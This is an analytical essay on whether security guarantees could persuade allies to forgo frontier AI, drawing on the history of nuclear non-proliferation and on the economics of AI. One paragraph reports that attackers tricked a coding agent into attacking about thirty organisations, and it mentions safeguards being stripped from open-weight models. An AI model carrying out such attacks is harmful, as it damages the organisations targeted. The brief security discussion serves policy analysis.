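### Whether sharing spreads dangerous capability

Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to capable models could aid cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. They also cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe which suggests that sharing technology can intensify a race, because a state that has almost caught up is more likely to think it can win. The worry has a nuclear precedent. The United States shared civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace from the 1950s, and michel notes that this may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

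One reply is that attackers already have capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The group used ordinary commercial accounts, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Attackers can also download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. Refusing an ally access to the best models would not have stopped either kind of attacker, and would have left the ally with weaker defences.

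But the best closed models were still considerably more dangerous in mid-2026. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 tested whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. The most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run any program the model chose. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models did on an average of 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates the danger of those models as customers use them, but it is a reasonable guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

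The objection is therefore strong against handing over frontier weights but much weaker against monitored use. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that developers prioritize allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and emergency response teams, even when they restrict access for everyone else. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent in space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

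An ally that trained its own frontier model would hold another set of dangerous weights and could publish them, as Mistral does with its largest model. If access to the guarantor's models persuaded the ally to stop training its own, such weights might have fewer places to leak from. But if the ally accepted access and kept building, the guarantor would have added to the danger, which is a good reason to make restraint an explicit condition.

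A guarantor could also offer access only to allies it trusts to keep secrets. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects that if the great powers lock up their best models, other countries will need hardened data centres, strict export controls and well-guarded weights to remain trusted partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a strategy built around close treaty allies that would leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would offer nothing to the Emirates, which have the money for a large AI programme and already train their own models.

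## The case that military protection cannot make up for economic loss

An ally that gave up nuclear weapons saved money, whereas an ally that gave up frontier AI would lose a possible source of income. In the late 1960s, even a modest force of 30 to 50 bombers, 50 missiles and 100 plutonium warheads would have cost about $1.7 billion over ten years. France had spent an estimated $8.4 billion on its larger programme by 1969. Nuclear forces earned no revenue and tied up scientists and engineers whom an ally under American protection could employ elsewhere. A frontier model is expensive too, but its developer can sell it to every industry.

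### How the nuclear bargain protected civil industry

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left civil nuclear power alone, because the allies with the most to lose insisted on it. Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told the US Secretary of State that many West German critics feared for their civil nuclear programmes and expected to miss out on the technological spin-off from weapons work. The foreign minister, Willy Brandt, supported the treaty in principle but told parliament that it must not widen the technological gap with the nuclear powers. Other politicians worried that inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets.

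West German scientists disagreed about how much the country could lose. Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert, told ministers that missing the spin-off from weapons development would not damage civil research, while the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker warned that the treaty would harm both industry and science. The American and British governments responded to the worry with assurances. The treaty's preamble accordingly includes the principle that the civil benefits of nuclear technology, including by-products of weapons development, should be available to all members.

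When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, it attached its own interpretation, which the lawyers' group IALANA reprinted in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). The government insisted that the treaty must never hamper civil nuclear research, and that nobody could deny a state equipment merely by alleging that it might use the equipment for weapons. It also quoted an American assurance that the treaty did not ask any country to "accept a status of technological dependency". On ratifying in 1975, it declared that the treaty would not lead to discrimination against its nuclear industry in international competition, according to the text in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976). In both documents, West Germany also stated its understanding that NATO would continue to ensure its security,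 so it wanted commercial equality as well as protection.

Japan made similar demands. In the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969), officials recalled asking the United States for a clause in the main text to protect peaceful uses, and said their request helped produce Article IV. They had also wanted the nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as other states. The Soviet Union refused, but the United States and Britain volunteered to open their civil facilities, so Japan's competitors there would bear some of the same burden. The ministry had an interest in presenting its diplomacy as a success, but the treaty does contain most of what it asked for.

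Japan even gained economically from joining the treaty. Its power industry bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, which could suspend deliveries to a country that had not accepted the treaty's inspections. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975) argued that ratification would make the fuel supply more secure and technical cooperation easier. It also noted that Japan could withdraw if it faced an emergency that required nuclear weapons.

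Economic assurances alone did not resolve West Germany's objections. Hughes judged that the deeper objections were political and military. West Germans feared that the superpowers had secretly made a deal, and they resented permanent inferiority to Britain and France. An ally asked to forgo frontier AI might feel the same resentment even if the guarantor compensated it for every lost sale.

Civil and military nuclear technology were never fully separate. Most power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but an enrichment plant can make either grade of uranium. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, notes that Japan and West Germany have enrichment and reprocessing capabilities, while agreements with the United States forbid South Korea to reprocess. Inspections and negotiated limits did much to keep civil industry separate from weapons.

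A similar exception would be harder to write for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) classes nuclear technology as partly separable and AI as completely inseparable, because the same AI technology has extreme military and economic value. It also contrasts the stigma of building nuclear weapons with the prestige of building AI. The paper goes too far in calling it impossible to restrict military AI while permitting civil AI, since states could ban particular uses, such as letting a model launch weapons. But a pledge not to train frontier models applies before anyone has decided how to use them. The same model can help a company write software and find flaws in an adversary's software, so an ally that agrees not to train it also gives up a product it could have sold.

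### What a buyer of models keeps

The economic loss depends on which gains require developing a model rather than just using one. Users gain from cheaper and better services, wherever the developer is based. The developer's home country also gets skilled workers, firms founded by former staff, taxes on the developer's profits, and bargaining power over countries that need the model.

The gains to users are the best measured. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much American adults would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median was much lower, rising from $3.40 to $11.40, because a minority of users value the tools very highly. In slides on the research, Collis shows that about 44% of users would give up the tools for $1,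 while 12% would refuse $400.

Multiplying the mean valuation by the number of users gives the consumer surplus, the value that people get beyond what they pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that the surplus for 115 million adult users in the United States was $172 billion a year in March 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, and growth came from new users.

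A buyer keeps most of this surplus, because a French subscriber to an American chatbot gets much the same service as an American subscriber. For an ally with 20 million users who valued chatbots as highly as Americans do, the surplus would be about $30 billion a year. That figure overstates what a guarantor could add by selling its best models, because it measures the loss of all chatbots, and an ally refused the newest model would still have older ones and open-weight alternatives. But the surveys do not cover the gains to businesses, which may be larger.

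Users have so far gained much more from AI than developers have. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson, who compare $97 billion in American consumer surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion in US revenue for the main providers. Collis concludes that about 93% of the welfare gains went to consumers. Since revenue is not profit, the developers' share was probably even smaller.

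The economic loss from forgoing frontier AI may grow. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe frontier laboratories as commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. Investors are in effect subsidizing today's cheap services and will eventually want a return. If they get it through higher prices, buyers will keep less of the surplus and the developers' home countries will collect more tax. If they don't get a return, some laboratories may fail or be taken over, and a government that had financed a national developer could lose its money.

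A country that buys AI from foreign developers could recover some of the profits by investing in them, but it would not collect their corporation tax or the income tax on their staff. Those revenues will probably go to very few countries, since Stanford HAI finds that AI investment is heavily concentrated in a small number of countries, companies and deals.

Leicht doubts that allies would miss out on much profit, and calls model-building "a low-margin, winner-takes-all element" of the AI industry. Those two descriptions are in tension, since a company that took the whole market could raise its prices. But an ally's developer in fifth place would earn little whether margins were low or high. Leicht also points out that a developer following the frontier may have to spend more each year to keep up, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders.

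If an ally pledged to forgo frontier AI, its engineers would still learn a good deal from adapting and deploying foreign models, but not how to run a very large training project. An ally can also benefit from foreign laboratories on its soil, as France did when researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta left to found Mistral. The pledge might not stop such companies from starting, but it would limit what they could build.

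Supporting a national developer can also reduce the gains to users. Leicht warns that governments protect their champions by regulating foreign competitors and steering public purchasing towards domestic products. Leicht suggests, for example, that the video service approved for French civil servants works poorly. If similar protection left firms with an inferior AI model, they could lose more than the national developer earned.

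The biggest loss for countries that buy frontier AI is bargaining power. A country with its own frontier model can turn down a bad offer from a foreign supplier, and can sell to countries that want an alternative. Buyers cannot stockpile AI as they can oil, because each use of a model takes computing power. Leicht fears that a dominant AI power could eventually demand land, military bases or resources from countries with nothing to withhold in return.

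The problem may be worse if the guarantor also supplies the ally's AI. Lanoszka argues that economic and technological dependence gives a guarantor its best means of stopping an ally's nuclear programme. An ally that ran its industry on the guarantor's models would give the guarantor similar leverage over many other decisions.

### Adding economic gains to the example

In the earlier invented example, a national model gave the ally security worth 100 and cost 60. A guarantee was worth 100*c* − 20, where *c* was the chance that the guarantor would keep its word. Now suppose that developing the model at home also brings economic gains worth 70, while buying access to the guarantor's models brings 40. The difference of 30 represents the profits, taxes, skills and bargaining power the ally would lose by buying access.

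Developing at home is now worth 100 + 70 − 60 = 110. A guarantee without access is worth at most 80, even if the ally is certain that the guarantor will keep its word, so the ally should refuse it. If the guarantor offers access as well, the ally should accept when

100*c* − 20 + 40 > 110, or *c* > 0.9.

This assumes the guarantor would keep supplying its models even if it failed to defend the ally. If both promises held or failed together, the ally would need *c* above about 0.93.

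More generally, if home development brings economic gains of *H* and access brings *A*, the ally should accept when

*c* > 0.6 + (*H* − *A*)/100.

The size of AI's economic benefits therefore does not by itself determine whether the ally accepts the guarantee. If the gains from developing and from buying both doubled, the gap between them would double too and the ally would refuse, but if both rose by 50, its decision would not change. The guarantor can also narrow the gap with money. At *c* = 0.8, the guarantee with access is worth 100, so a payment of more than 10 would persuade the ally to accept, if the ally trusted the guarantor to pay.

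The calculation is too generous to home development, because it assumes that the ally's model will succeed. Suppose that the model would certainly be good enough for defence but might fail commercially because customers preferred American products. After such a failure the ally would still have security worth 100 and could buy access worth 40, which leaves 80 after the cost of 60. If *p* is the chance of commercial success, the attempt is worth

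110*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 + 30*p*.

At *c* = 0.8 the ally should therefore take the guarantor's offer whenever *p* is below two-thirds. If failure left the model useless for defence too, and the guarantor no longer offered protection, the ally would end up at −20. It should then accept the offer unless it was more than about 92% sure of success.

Few allies could credibly claim even a two-in-three chance, given how far they trail the United States and China. The economic objection is therefore convincing for an ally that could build a competitive industry, but much less so for today's allies.

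The guarantor could also discourage an attempt by refusing to sell to any ally that made one. In the case where only the commercial side might fail, a failed attempt would then leave the ally with 40, so it should accept the offer unless its chance of success exceeded about 86%. But an ally might reasonably see this threat as proof that it needed a model of its own.

### Who captures the gains

The 30-point gap in the example depends on who ends up with the money AI generates. Developers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value their inventions create. A promising drug designed by an AI model still needs laboratory tests, trials with patients and a factory to make it. If several developers sell similar models, competition will hold down prices, and more of the gain will go to whoever owns the factories, data and know-how that remain scarce.

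Many of those owners are in allied countries. European, Japanese and South Korean firms are strong in advanced manufacturing, and they hold production data and practical knowledge that an American AI company cannot easily reproduce. If such firms earned enough from access to raise its value from 40 to 60 in the example, the credibility the ally required would fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

The estimate that consumers received 93% of the gains in 2024 gives this view some support, but it comes from a market in which companies were spending heavily to attract users. It also does not cover industrial customers, who might pay far more for a model they could not replace. If two or three American developers ended up with the only models good enough for industrial work, they could charge high prices for them.

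Leicht is less optimistic because an early lead in AI could compound. A leading developer can use its best model to help build the next one, spend its revenue on more chips and restrict what competitors can see. Its industrial customers might discover a new material a few months before foreign rivals, patent it, test products made from it and use the results to improve the next design. Leicht compares this with high-frequency trading, where firms pay for enormous infrastructure to gain microseconds. An ally that was always a few months behind could gradually lose its markets, and with them the bargaining power it needed to secure better access.

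Even small differences in growth would become large if they lasted. If developing frontier AI at home made an economy grow by one extra percentage point a year, after twenty years it would be about a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI development to bring a substantial and sustained rise in growth rates. But this is an assumption about what governments believe, and the paper does not estimate how much of the extra growth would go to developers' home countries. Countries that bought and used the models might share in most of it.

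Leicht also accepts that a lead of a few months may matter little where a new product takes two years to reach the production line. The lead matters more as factories and laboratories speed up, and as American companies build more of their own. The United States has an incentive to encourage that building because it would reduce its dependence on allies' manufacturing.

Compounding also makes a national model harder to build, because an ally's own developer is less likely to catch up if the leaders pull further ahead every year, however valuable success would be. Leicht recommends that allies strengthen their manufacturing first, and estimates that a serious joint attempt would cost around $500 billion over four years.

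The terms of access determine how much the lead matters to the ally's other industries. If a German machine-tool maker gets each new model on the same day and at the same price as its American competitors, the model itself gives neither side a head start. But the American developer may still use unreleased models for its own research, and its home country still collects the taxes. A guarantor asking for restraint would have to offer its best models without delay, because older versions or late releases would leave the ally's manufacturers with the disadvantage that Leicht describes.

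## Did guarantees or threats keep allies non-nuclear?

The proposed bargain over AI is based on the belief that American protection persuaded Japan, South Korea and West Germany not to build nuclear weapons. None of the three built them, but neither did most other countries, and the United States often pressured the governments it was protecting. If these allies stayed non-nuclear mainly because of that pressure, an offer of protection alone would achieve much less.

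### What the statistics can show

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that security guarantees make countries significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

*When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) reviews the evidence and shows that other researchers disagree. Singh and Way (2004) and Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but found no clear effect on whether they tried to. Fuhrmann (2009) and Müller and Schmidt (2010) found that such states were more likely to start a programme or get a bomb. Narang attributes the conflict partly to differences in method and in the countries and years covered. The studies generally estimate that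 a guarantee reduces proliferation, but the effect varies so much between cases that most of them cannot rule out no effect.

Another problem, as with military spending, is that guarantors tend to protect states in danger. Comparing South Korea with Ireland could make a guarantee look useless even if it had kept South Korea non-nuclear.

Another difficulty is deciding which countries had a nuclear weapons programme. A widely used dataset that Lanoszka reproduces lists weapons activity in South Korea from 1959 to 1978 but none in West Germany, although it joined a project to develop nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Narang, by contrast, names South Korea and Taiwan as allies that did not pursue nuclear weapons. So few countries have had programmes that reclassifying two or three could change the result.

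Narang's own test compares allies with one another rather than with unprotected states. It covers 64 states that had a defence pact with a nuclear power at some point between 1950 and 2001. Allies whose treaties provided for close military integration, such as a joint command or bases on each other's soil, were 19.7% less likely to pursue a bomb in a given year than allies whose treaties did not. The analysis was a draft with few controls, but it suggests that a guarantor has to do more than sign a treaty.

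Simple counts give less support to the idea that the American umbrella kept allies non-nuclear. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka finds that five of America's 14 NATO allies at least considered acquiring a bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

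That comparison is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union sent troops into Hungary when its government tried to leave the Warsaw Pact, so Soviet allies had less freedom to consider a bomb. The Warsaw Pact's rate also rests on a single programme, and one more would have doubled it. Still, the counts show that many protected states wanted more than protection. Of the NATO allies that considered a bomb, only Britain and France went on to build one, so something stopped the others.

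### West Germany, 1954 to 1969

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the Western occupying powers agreed to restore its sovereignty. West Germany joined NATO the next year. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops in the country, stationed nuclear weapons there and later gave West German forces physical access to some of them. Miller thinks this was perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made to an ally.

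Chancellor Konrad Adenauer doubted that it would last. President Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive soldiers, and in July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that his most senior military officer hoped to cut the US Army by a third. Eisenhower decided against taking divisions out of Europe, but Adenauer still wrote that autumn that the Americans would be gone from Germany within three or four years. He also made his minister of atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, minister of defence. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. This did not break the letter of the 1954 promise, because the work would take place outside West Germany. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in France in 1958.

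Lanoszka argues that fear of losing American troops drove Adenauer to the project. The timing supports this, because Bonn's relations with Moscow had been improving and the nuclear part of the American promise had not changed.

West Germany then kept its position vague. Adenauer told President Kennedy that the 1954 promise held only as long as circumstances stayed the same. The United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, partly to give the Germans a nuclear role without a bomb of their own. Britain and France disliked it, and the Soviet Union would not sign a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. President Johnson dropped the plan, and Miller notes that West Germany then showed some interest in nuclear weapons again.

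The United States also made threats. When Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle in January 1963, the Kennedy administration warned that it might pull its forces out of Europe. The West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed the country's ties to NATO and the United States. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) draws on this period to argue that a guarantor may have to threaten to abandon an ally to keep it from building a bomb.

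Lanoszka thinks the threats mattered less than that. The US government wanted to bring troops home to save money, but doing so would have weakened Europe's defences and further alarmed the West German government. It struggled even to get the increasingly rich West Germans to offset the cost of the troops.

Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, recounts that Strauss, by then finance minister, led the opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because he feared it would constrain West Germany, while Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, led its supporters. Brandt became chancellor after the election of September 1969 and signed the treaty in November, on the understanding that the American nuclear guarantee would continue.

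Both accounts can be partly right. American threats in 1963 probably made a national programme, or another joint one with France, look too dangerous to try. But they do not explain why West Germany signed the treaty only in November 1969, after the election had made Brandt chancellor, when it had been open for signature since July 1968. The guarantee probably mattered to both outcomes, since a threat of abandonment would have had little effect if Bonn had thought the protection worthless.

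### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States, which kept troops and nuclear weapons in the country. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would keep its treaties and its nuclear umbrella but expected Asian allies to provide more of the soldiers. The following year, after hardly any consultation, his administration told South Korea that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops, roughly a third of those in the country. President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme, and his government arranged to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

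American officials discovered the programme in the mid-1970s and spent about two years trying to stop it. They held up financing for a nuclear power station that South Korea badly wanted, and warned Park's government that it was risking the wider partnership, including security cooperation. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976.

The threats clearly changed that decision. It is harder to tell whether the power station or the alliance mattered more, because American officials threatened both at once. Lanoszka stresses South Korea's non-military dependence on the United States, and notes that the programme was still primitive, which made it an easy target.

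The success was incomplete. President Carter took office in 1977 planning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could solve the problem by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, since South Korea already had one. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but South Korea kept breaking nuclear inspection rules into the early 1980s.

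The scientist's suggestion is good evidence about what reassures an ally. Although the treaty and the nuclear weapons were still in place, a well-informed South Korean could believe, because the troops were leaving, that his country had no nuclear umbrella.

### Japan's hedging

Japan never started a weapons programme, so of the three cases it best supports the view that guarantees prevent proliferation. It had a security treaty with the United States and a large American military presence, and the sea made an invasion of Japan much less likely than an invasion of West Germany. Eisenhower's plan to rely on nuclear weapons instead of soldiers therefore worried the Japanese government less than it worried the West German one.

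China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, changed this. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato went to Washington in January 1965, and President Johnson assured him that the United States would keep its commitment to defend Japan. Later in the decade, as the American war in Vietnam went badly, Japanese leaders worried about how much support they could expect, and they made centrifuge enrichment of uranium a national priority. The programme would also bring Japan closer to being able to build a bomb.

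The United States threatened Japan much less than it threatened South Korea. Lanoszka writes that the Ford administration, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons, did not push Japan as hard as it could have for a clear commitment. Japan did depend on American nuclear fuel, which gave it a commercial reason to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. Lanoszka attributes the ratification to domestic politics and the inspection terms Japan had negotiated.

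The Japanese public's aversion to nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki could also explain much of this restraint. Both the aversion and the guarantee were present throughout, so the case does not show how much each contributed. But of the two, only the guarantee explains why Japan's interest in centrifuges grew when confidence in the United States fell.

Allies' statements of doubt are less reliable evidence than what they build. Narang quotes Yukio Sato, a former Japanese ambassador to the United Nations, who wrote that Japanese misgivings persisted even though successive U.S. presidents had reaffirmed the commitment. But allies have a reason to sound worried even when they are not, because it may get them more troops or a closer role in planning.

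### Protection, threats or sanctions

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, conclude that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees decide the bomb is essential to their security. In their theory, a protected state sees little benefit in a bomb if its ally shares all its serious threats and can deal with them. Miller objects that West Germany was interested in nuclear weapons even though it had such an ally. Its only serious threat, the Soviet Union, was also America's main enemy.

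The theory better explains the Asian cases, where American and allied interests diverged. Nixon was seeking better relations with China while South Korea and Japan still feared it, and both allies stepped up their nuclear activities in those years. The theory can also explain West Germany if Adenauer worried that the United States might later care less about defending Europe. But if any worry about the future counts, the theory would predict that every ally wants a bomb.

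Gerzhoy's view is close to this. According to Miller's review, he argues that an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure of its guarantor and will always have some interest in nuclear weapons. The guarantor therefore has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally continues and promise to maintain it if the ally stops. This works better the more the ally depends on that protection. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, likewise advises against relying on assurance or coercion alone.

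Lanoszka points out that if allies seek nuclear weapons because they fear abandonment, threatening to abandon them should make them want the weapons more.

Some invented numbers show when each is right. Suppose that American protection is worth 100 to an ally and a nuclear programme is worth 50. Let *c* be the chance that the ally keeps its protection if it stops the programme, and *d* the chance that it keeps it if it carries on. The ally should stop when

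100*c* > 100*d* + 50, or *c* − *d* > 0.5.

If *c* is 0.9 and the threat lowers *d* to 0.2, the ally stops. But if the threat also damages the ally's trust, so that *c* falls to 0.5 and *d* to 0.1, the gap is only 0.4 and the ally continues. A threat therefore works only if the ally believes it will be safe after giving in. Miller asks how a guarantor can convince an ally of this in practice, since Gerzhoy does not say how many troops or how much consultation would be enough.

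A survey of 110 foreign-policy experts and officials in 16 European NATO countries, done between November 2023 and March 2024, gives some evidence for the distinction. Respondents rated from one to five how much they supported their own country acquiring nuclear weapons, first in general and then in several imagined situations.

| Situation | Average support |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 |
| The country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
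| The United States will not defend the country unless it spends more | 2.18 |
| The United States refuses to defend the country, or withdraws its troops, whatever the country does | 2.35 |

In the survey, an unconditional American withdrawal raised support for a national bomb more than a conditional threat did. Nearly half of the respondents named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb. However, the threat concerned defence spending, so it did not test Gerzhoy's argument directly. Respondents may also have exaggerated their interest in nuclear weapons to discourage the United States from leaving. Most still opposed a national bomb in every situation, which suggests that other things also hold these countries back.

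Miller puts more weight on the fear of sanctions. If a government expects the United States to cut off aid, trade or nuclear supplies, it may never start a programme, and the threat will then leave little trace in the record. Miller argues that the United States had no credible reputation for imposing such sanctions until the 1970s, when it stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. That would explain why West Germany risked starting a programme in the 1950s and why fewer allies did later.

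Lanoszka doubts that those cases taught other countries much. American officials acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, and both South Korea and Taiwan later resumed their nuclear weapons efforts. The date also coincides with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of sanctions from that of the treaty. West Germany and Japan, the two richest of the allies, signed the treaty without facing serious sanctions.

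Lanoszka concludes that a guarantor can prevent an ally's nuclear programme more easily than it can reverse one. Troops on the ground are the best means of prevention. The best means of reversing a programme is the ally's dependence on the guarantor's money and technology, because the guarantor can use that dependence without threatening the alliance itself.

Lanoszka's account fits the three cases best. Japan had a stable guarantee and never started a nuclear weapons programme. West Germany and South Korea both started one after hearing of US troop cuts. The United States stopped South Korea's programme when it could withhold a power station, but struggled with West Germany, which needed less from it. The theory does not fully explain the final decisions in West Germany and Japan, so Lanoszka also uses domestic politics to explain them. Gerzhoy's account fits the South Korean case nearly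 as well, because the US warning to Seoul covered security as well as reactors.

### When a credible guarantee backfires

All these explanations treat a more credible guarantee as more reassuring. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, thought the Russians would be deterred if they believed American retaliation was 5% likely, but the Europeans would be reassured only if they believed it was 95% likely. Sukin argues in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that a guarantee that credible could frighten the Europeans for a different reason.

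An ally may fear that its guarantor will defend it too aggressively, because the ally would suffer most from a war in its own region. A distant guarantor may be readier to escalate than the ally is, especially if it also wants to impress other allies and enemies. Measures that make its promise believable, such as forward bases and direct threats, can also raise the risk of war. Sukin distinguishes this fear from the usual fear of entrapment in somebody else's conflict.

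An ally with this fear might build up its own forces to gain influence over the guarantor. British leaders reasoned in a similar way when they decided to develop thermonuclear weapons in the 1950s.

Sukin tested the idea on 1,233 people in the United Kingdom in April and May 2021. They read about a Russian attack on a NATO member, in versions that made the American guarantee more or less credible, then gave their views on British military spending. Sukin found little sign that the more credible versions reduced support for British forces, as would be expected if guarantees replace national arms. A credible guarantee instead made people worry about an American-driven war and increased support for investing in Britain's nuclear forces.

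Britain already had nuclear weapons, so the experiment is better evidence about improving an arsenal than about starting one. Its participants were members of the public, who do not see the intelligence or private assurances that ministers do. In the West German and South Korean cases, the danger sign was a guarantee that seemed to be weakening. The backfire effect is probably secondary, but it helps explain why some allies want a say in decisions even when they trust the guarantor to defend them.

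### The umbrella in 2026

The guarantee is under more strain than at any time since the 1970s. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States promises in its 2026 defence strategy to keep extending nuclear deterrence to Europe but expects Europeans to take over their own conventional defence. That year the Trump administration also declared it would acquire Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally. It attacked Iran without telling its allies first, and threatened to leave NATO when they did not send ships to help.

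If Lanoszka is right that troops reassure allies more than a nuclear commitment does, the United States is keeping the less reassuring half of its promise. Adenauer and Park both turned to nuclear weapons when American troops seemed to be leaving, even though the American nuclear commitment had not formally changed.

*"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) lists six friendly countries that now have some public debate about acquiring their own nuclear weapons: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. Most are US treaty allies. Payne reports that one survey found Germans evenly split on whether their country needs nuclear weapons, while others found a majority against. Payne doubts that Germany will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under present conditions. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has instead begun talks with France about European deterrence,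 and in March 2026 President Macron announced a larger French arsenal and joint exercises with several allies.

South Korean opinion is more favourable to a bomb. *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that conservatives there have campaigned for one for more than a decade, and that President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly in 2023 that the country could build one. A new agreement with the United States that year calmed the debate but did not end it. In a 2024 survey of South Korean elites, 53% opposed nuclear weapons, but a majority said they would support them if an "America First" policy that disparaged allies returned to the White House. President Trump took office again in January 2025. The June 2026 Bulletin article still describes support for nuclear weapons among both the elite and the public.

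American resistance may be softening too. CSIS interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities, and 21 opposed letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. But 19 said opinion on the question had become more favourable over the past five or ten years. The government officially remains opposed, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said it would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe.

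An ally that tried to build nuclear weapons would still face a dangerous few years. Dalton points out that it would be exposed to sabotage, sanctions or attack until it had a force that could survive a first strike, perhaps 100 weapons or more. China has already punished South Korea and Japan economically for much smaller offences. American law would also require sanctions, so the US government would have to choose between tolerating the programme and breaking with the ally.

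These drawbacks make a rush to the bomb unlikely, and the Bulletin article predicts that more states will hedge instead. Continued restraint in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the guarantee is working, since allies may be holding back out of fear of the alternatives. American threats have probably become less effective too, because an ally that expects the United States to leave anyway has less to gain by obeying.

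### What each explanation implies for AI

If guarantees work mainly by preventing programmes from starting, a guarantor should make its offer before an ally has a serious frontier AI programme. Most allies do not have one yet. The offer would need to include something visible and costly that the guarantor could not quietly remove. Troops served this purpose in the nuclear case, and it would be hard to make a convincing offer on AI while withdrawing them.

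Under Gerzhoy's argument, a guarantor would threaten to stop protecting an ally that trains frontier models. A threat to end the alliance over an ally's bomb was at least plausible, because the bomb could have started a nuclear war that the United States would have had to join. An ally would find the same threat over a commercial product hard to believe, unless both governments had come to see frontier models as similarly dangerous. The threat would also have the least force against France, which has its own nuclear weapons. A guarantor might most want to use it there, because France is home to Mistral.

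According to Monteiro and Debs's theory, a guarantee removes an ally's motive to build its own capability only when the ally and its protector face the same threats. The United States and its allies both face the danger of Chinese or Russian cyberattacks. But only the allies face the danger of losing markets to American companies or coming under American pressure, so a guarantee would not remove those reasons for building a model.

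Sanctions would need a known rule and a government willing to enforce it. Allies knew by the late 1970s that the United States objected to their building a bomb, and most had signed a treaty not to build one. No treaty forbids them to train a frontier model, and the United States has recently criticised Europe for lacking an AI industry. The first ally sanctioned for training one would have good reason to call the sanctions protectionist, and others might respond by relying less on American suppliers.

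Lanoszka's emphasis on economic and technological leverage applies more easily to AI. A frontier developer needs thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed in the United States, much as South Korea needed foreign money and equipment for its reactors. The leverage is greatest before the ally has bought the chips or found another supplier. But the United States also had leverage over Japan and chose not to use all of it, because it wanted other things from Japan more. A guarantor might make the same choice about AI.

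Sukin's work suggests that some allies would want a frontier model even under a guarantee they fully believed. If the guarantor used AI to interpret warnings and plan its response to an attack, an ally might want its own system to check that the guarantor was not about to overreact. A firmer promise to fight would make this worry worse, and a role in the guarantor's planning, or access to the models used in it, would do more to relieve it.

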